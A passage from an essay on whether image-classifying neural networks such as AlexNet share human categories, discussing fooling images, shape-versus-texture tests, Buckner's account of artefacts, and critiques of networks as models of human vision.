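Firestone's argument about training is the least convincing part of his case. Shown a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people say "cat", while many networks label it "elephant". Networks trained on images in which texture didn't indicate the label chose "cat" too. Firestone takes this to mean that networks could always classify by shape, but their original training didn't require it. However, the new training changed the networks' weights, whereas the puppet show did not teach the babies about gravity.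 The result shows that this kind of network can learn to rely on shape, but not that the original network already had that ability and didn't use it.

Because performance can differ from competence, the fact that AlexNet labels a square of noise a robin is not enough to show that it lacks the human category "robin". But the distinction gives no reason to think that AlexNet has that category either.

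### Buckner on artefacts

Some researchers treat the features a network detects when it makes these errors as random noise, and others as real patterns in the data that people can't see. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) adds a third possibility, that some of them are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world, such as lens flare in a photograph.

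One of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when someone builds a signal with a sudden jump out of smooth waves. For a signal that switches between −1 and 1, the sum of the first *n* waves is

$$f_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

The true signal never rises above 1, but the sum of five waves peaks at about 1.18, just beside the jump. The sum of 125 waves also peaks at about 1.18, but closer to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but it exaggerates the signal's height. Buckner notes that it could help someone find the phases of a heartbeat in a recording, but might cause serious errors if they used it to set the voltage of a pacemaker.

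The features in fooling images may help AlexNet classify photographs but mislead it on static. If so, the robin label is evidence about how AlexNet processes images, but not much evidence about whether its category of robin resembles ours.

Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that networks detect real patterns that people miss. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, where most people have three, so they can see real colours that we can't, and a bird's plumage can look striking to them and dull to us. If networks similarly detect patterns we miss, a difference in categories would not be an error by the network. This is plausible for photographs of robins, but it does not justify the "robin" label on the noise square, which contains no robin to detect.

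He also connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions. Goodman thought we prefer "green" only out of established habit. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped us to notice features that helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust those features.

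The robin square can be described in the same way. AlexNet's training photographs fit the categories "robin" and "robin or this sort of static" equally well, because they include no static. People prefer the simpler category because of evolution and experience that AlexNet didn't have. On this view, it is unsurprising that AlexNet's category includes images that ours doesn't, even if the two match on most photographs.

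Buckner wants researchers to sort features by whether they predict labels, whether people can make sense of them, and whether the ones people can't make sense of are artefacts or real patterns. He suggests triangulation, which means applying many different systems to the same data and putting more trust in features that they all find. The ten-network experiment is a limited version of this. Its networks agreed, so their labels probably didn't depend on the quirks of one network. But all ten were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so they could all share an artefact of that architecture or training data.

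### Bowers and colleagues on models of human vision

Dujmović, Malhotra, Bowers and ten other researchers later made a broader case against networks as models of human vision in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022). They observed that the networks' reputation rests largely on how well they classify photographs and predict data such as people's errors. They recommended that researchers stop competing over predictions and build models that explain the results of controlled experiments, in which someone changes one thing to test a hypothesis.

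In ordinary photographs, cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that uses texture can predict people's answers about as well as one that uses shape. Finding out which one a network uses requires an image that separates shape from texture, such as the cat with elephant skin.

A January 2026 blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, describes another such test. Researchers keep the parts of an object but swap their relation, so that what was above is now below. People change their classification but the network doesn't, which suggests that it had learned the parts and not their arrangement. This tests arrangement more directly than Nguyen and colleagues' removal of repeated parts from fooling images. It is also better evidence about categories than the robin square, because it identifies a property that people use and the network doesn't.

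The post quotes Bowers and colleagues, who say such tests are scarce because peer review rewards research that highlights similarities between networks and people. This may be true of some work on vision, but fooling images became famous because they showed a difference.

Firestone also distrusts rankings of networks by their resemblance to people, because he worries that a low score can hide a similarity. He points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain. Bowers and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that a network can make good predictions and still differ from people, and both concerns could apply to the same ranking.

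Wichmann and Geirhos pose a narrower question in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), which concerns the answers that people and networks give. One way to compare those answers is error consistency, which measures whether two systems get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracy alone would predict. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and they are both right or both wrong on a share *c* of the images, then

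$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad c_{\text{chance}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The statistic κ measures how far two systems agree beyond chance, where agreeing on an image means both are right or both are wrong. Two systems that are each right on 80% of images would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. In 2020, comparisons of this kind still suggested that people and networks used very different strategies. κ is undefined for static, because every object label is wrong, so both accuracies are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

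In one of the replies published with Bowers and colleagues' article, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend the networks as a general framework for psychology. They argue that because the models have such a large capacity and can keep being extended, researchers can use them to study human thought as a whole without neglecting individual findings. This is a reason to keep working with networks, and it is compatible with the claim that current ones classify images differently from people.

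*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepts more of the criticism. It reports that networks' strategies are moving further from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate, and it proposes changes to the training data and learning algorithms. People recognised far more in images made using adversarially trained networks, which gives this proposal some support. If different training can bring a network's labels closer to people's, at least part of the disagreement over fooling images comes from what AlexNet happened to learn, and a network of the same design could learn something else.
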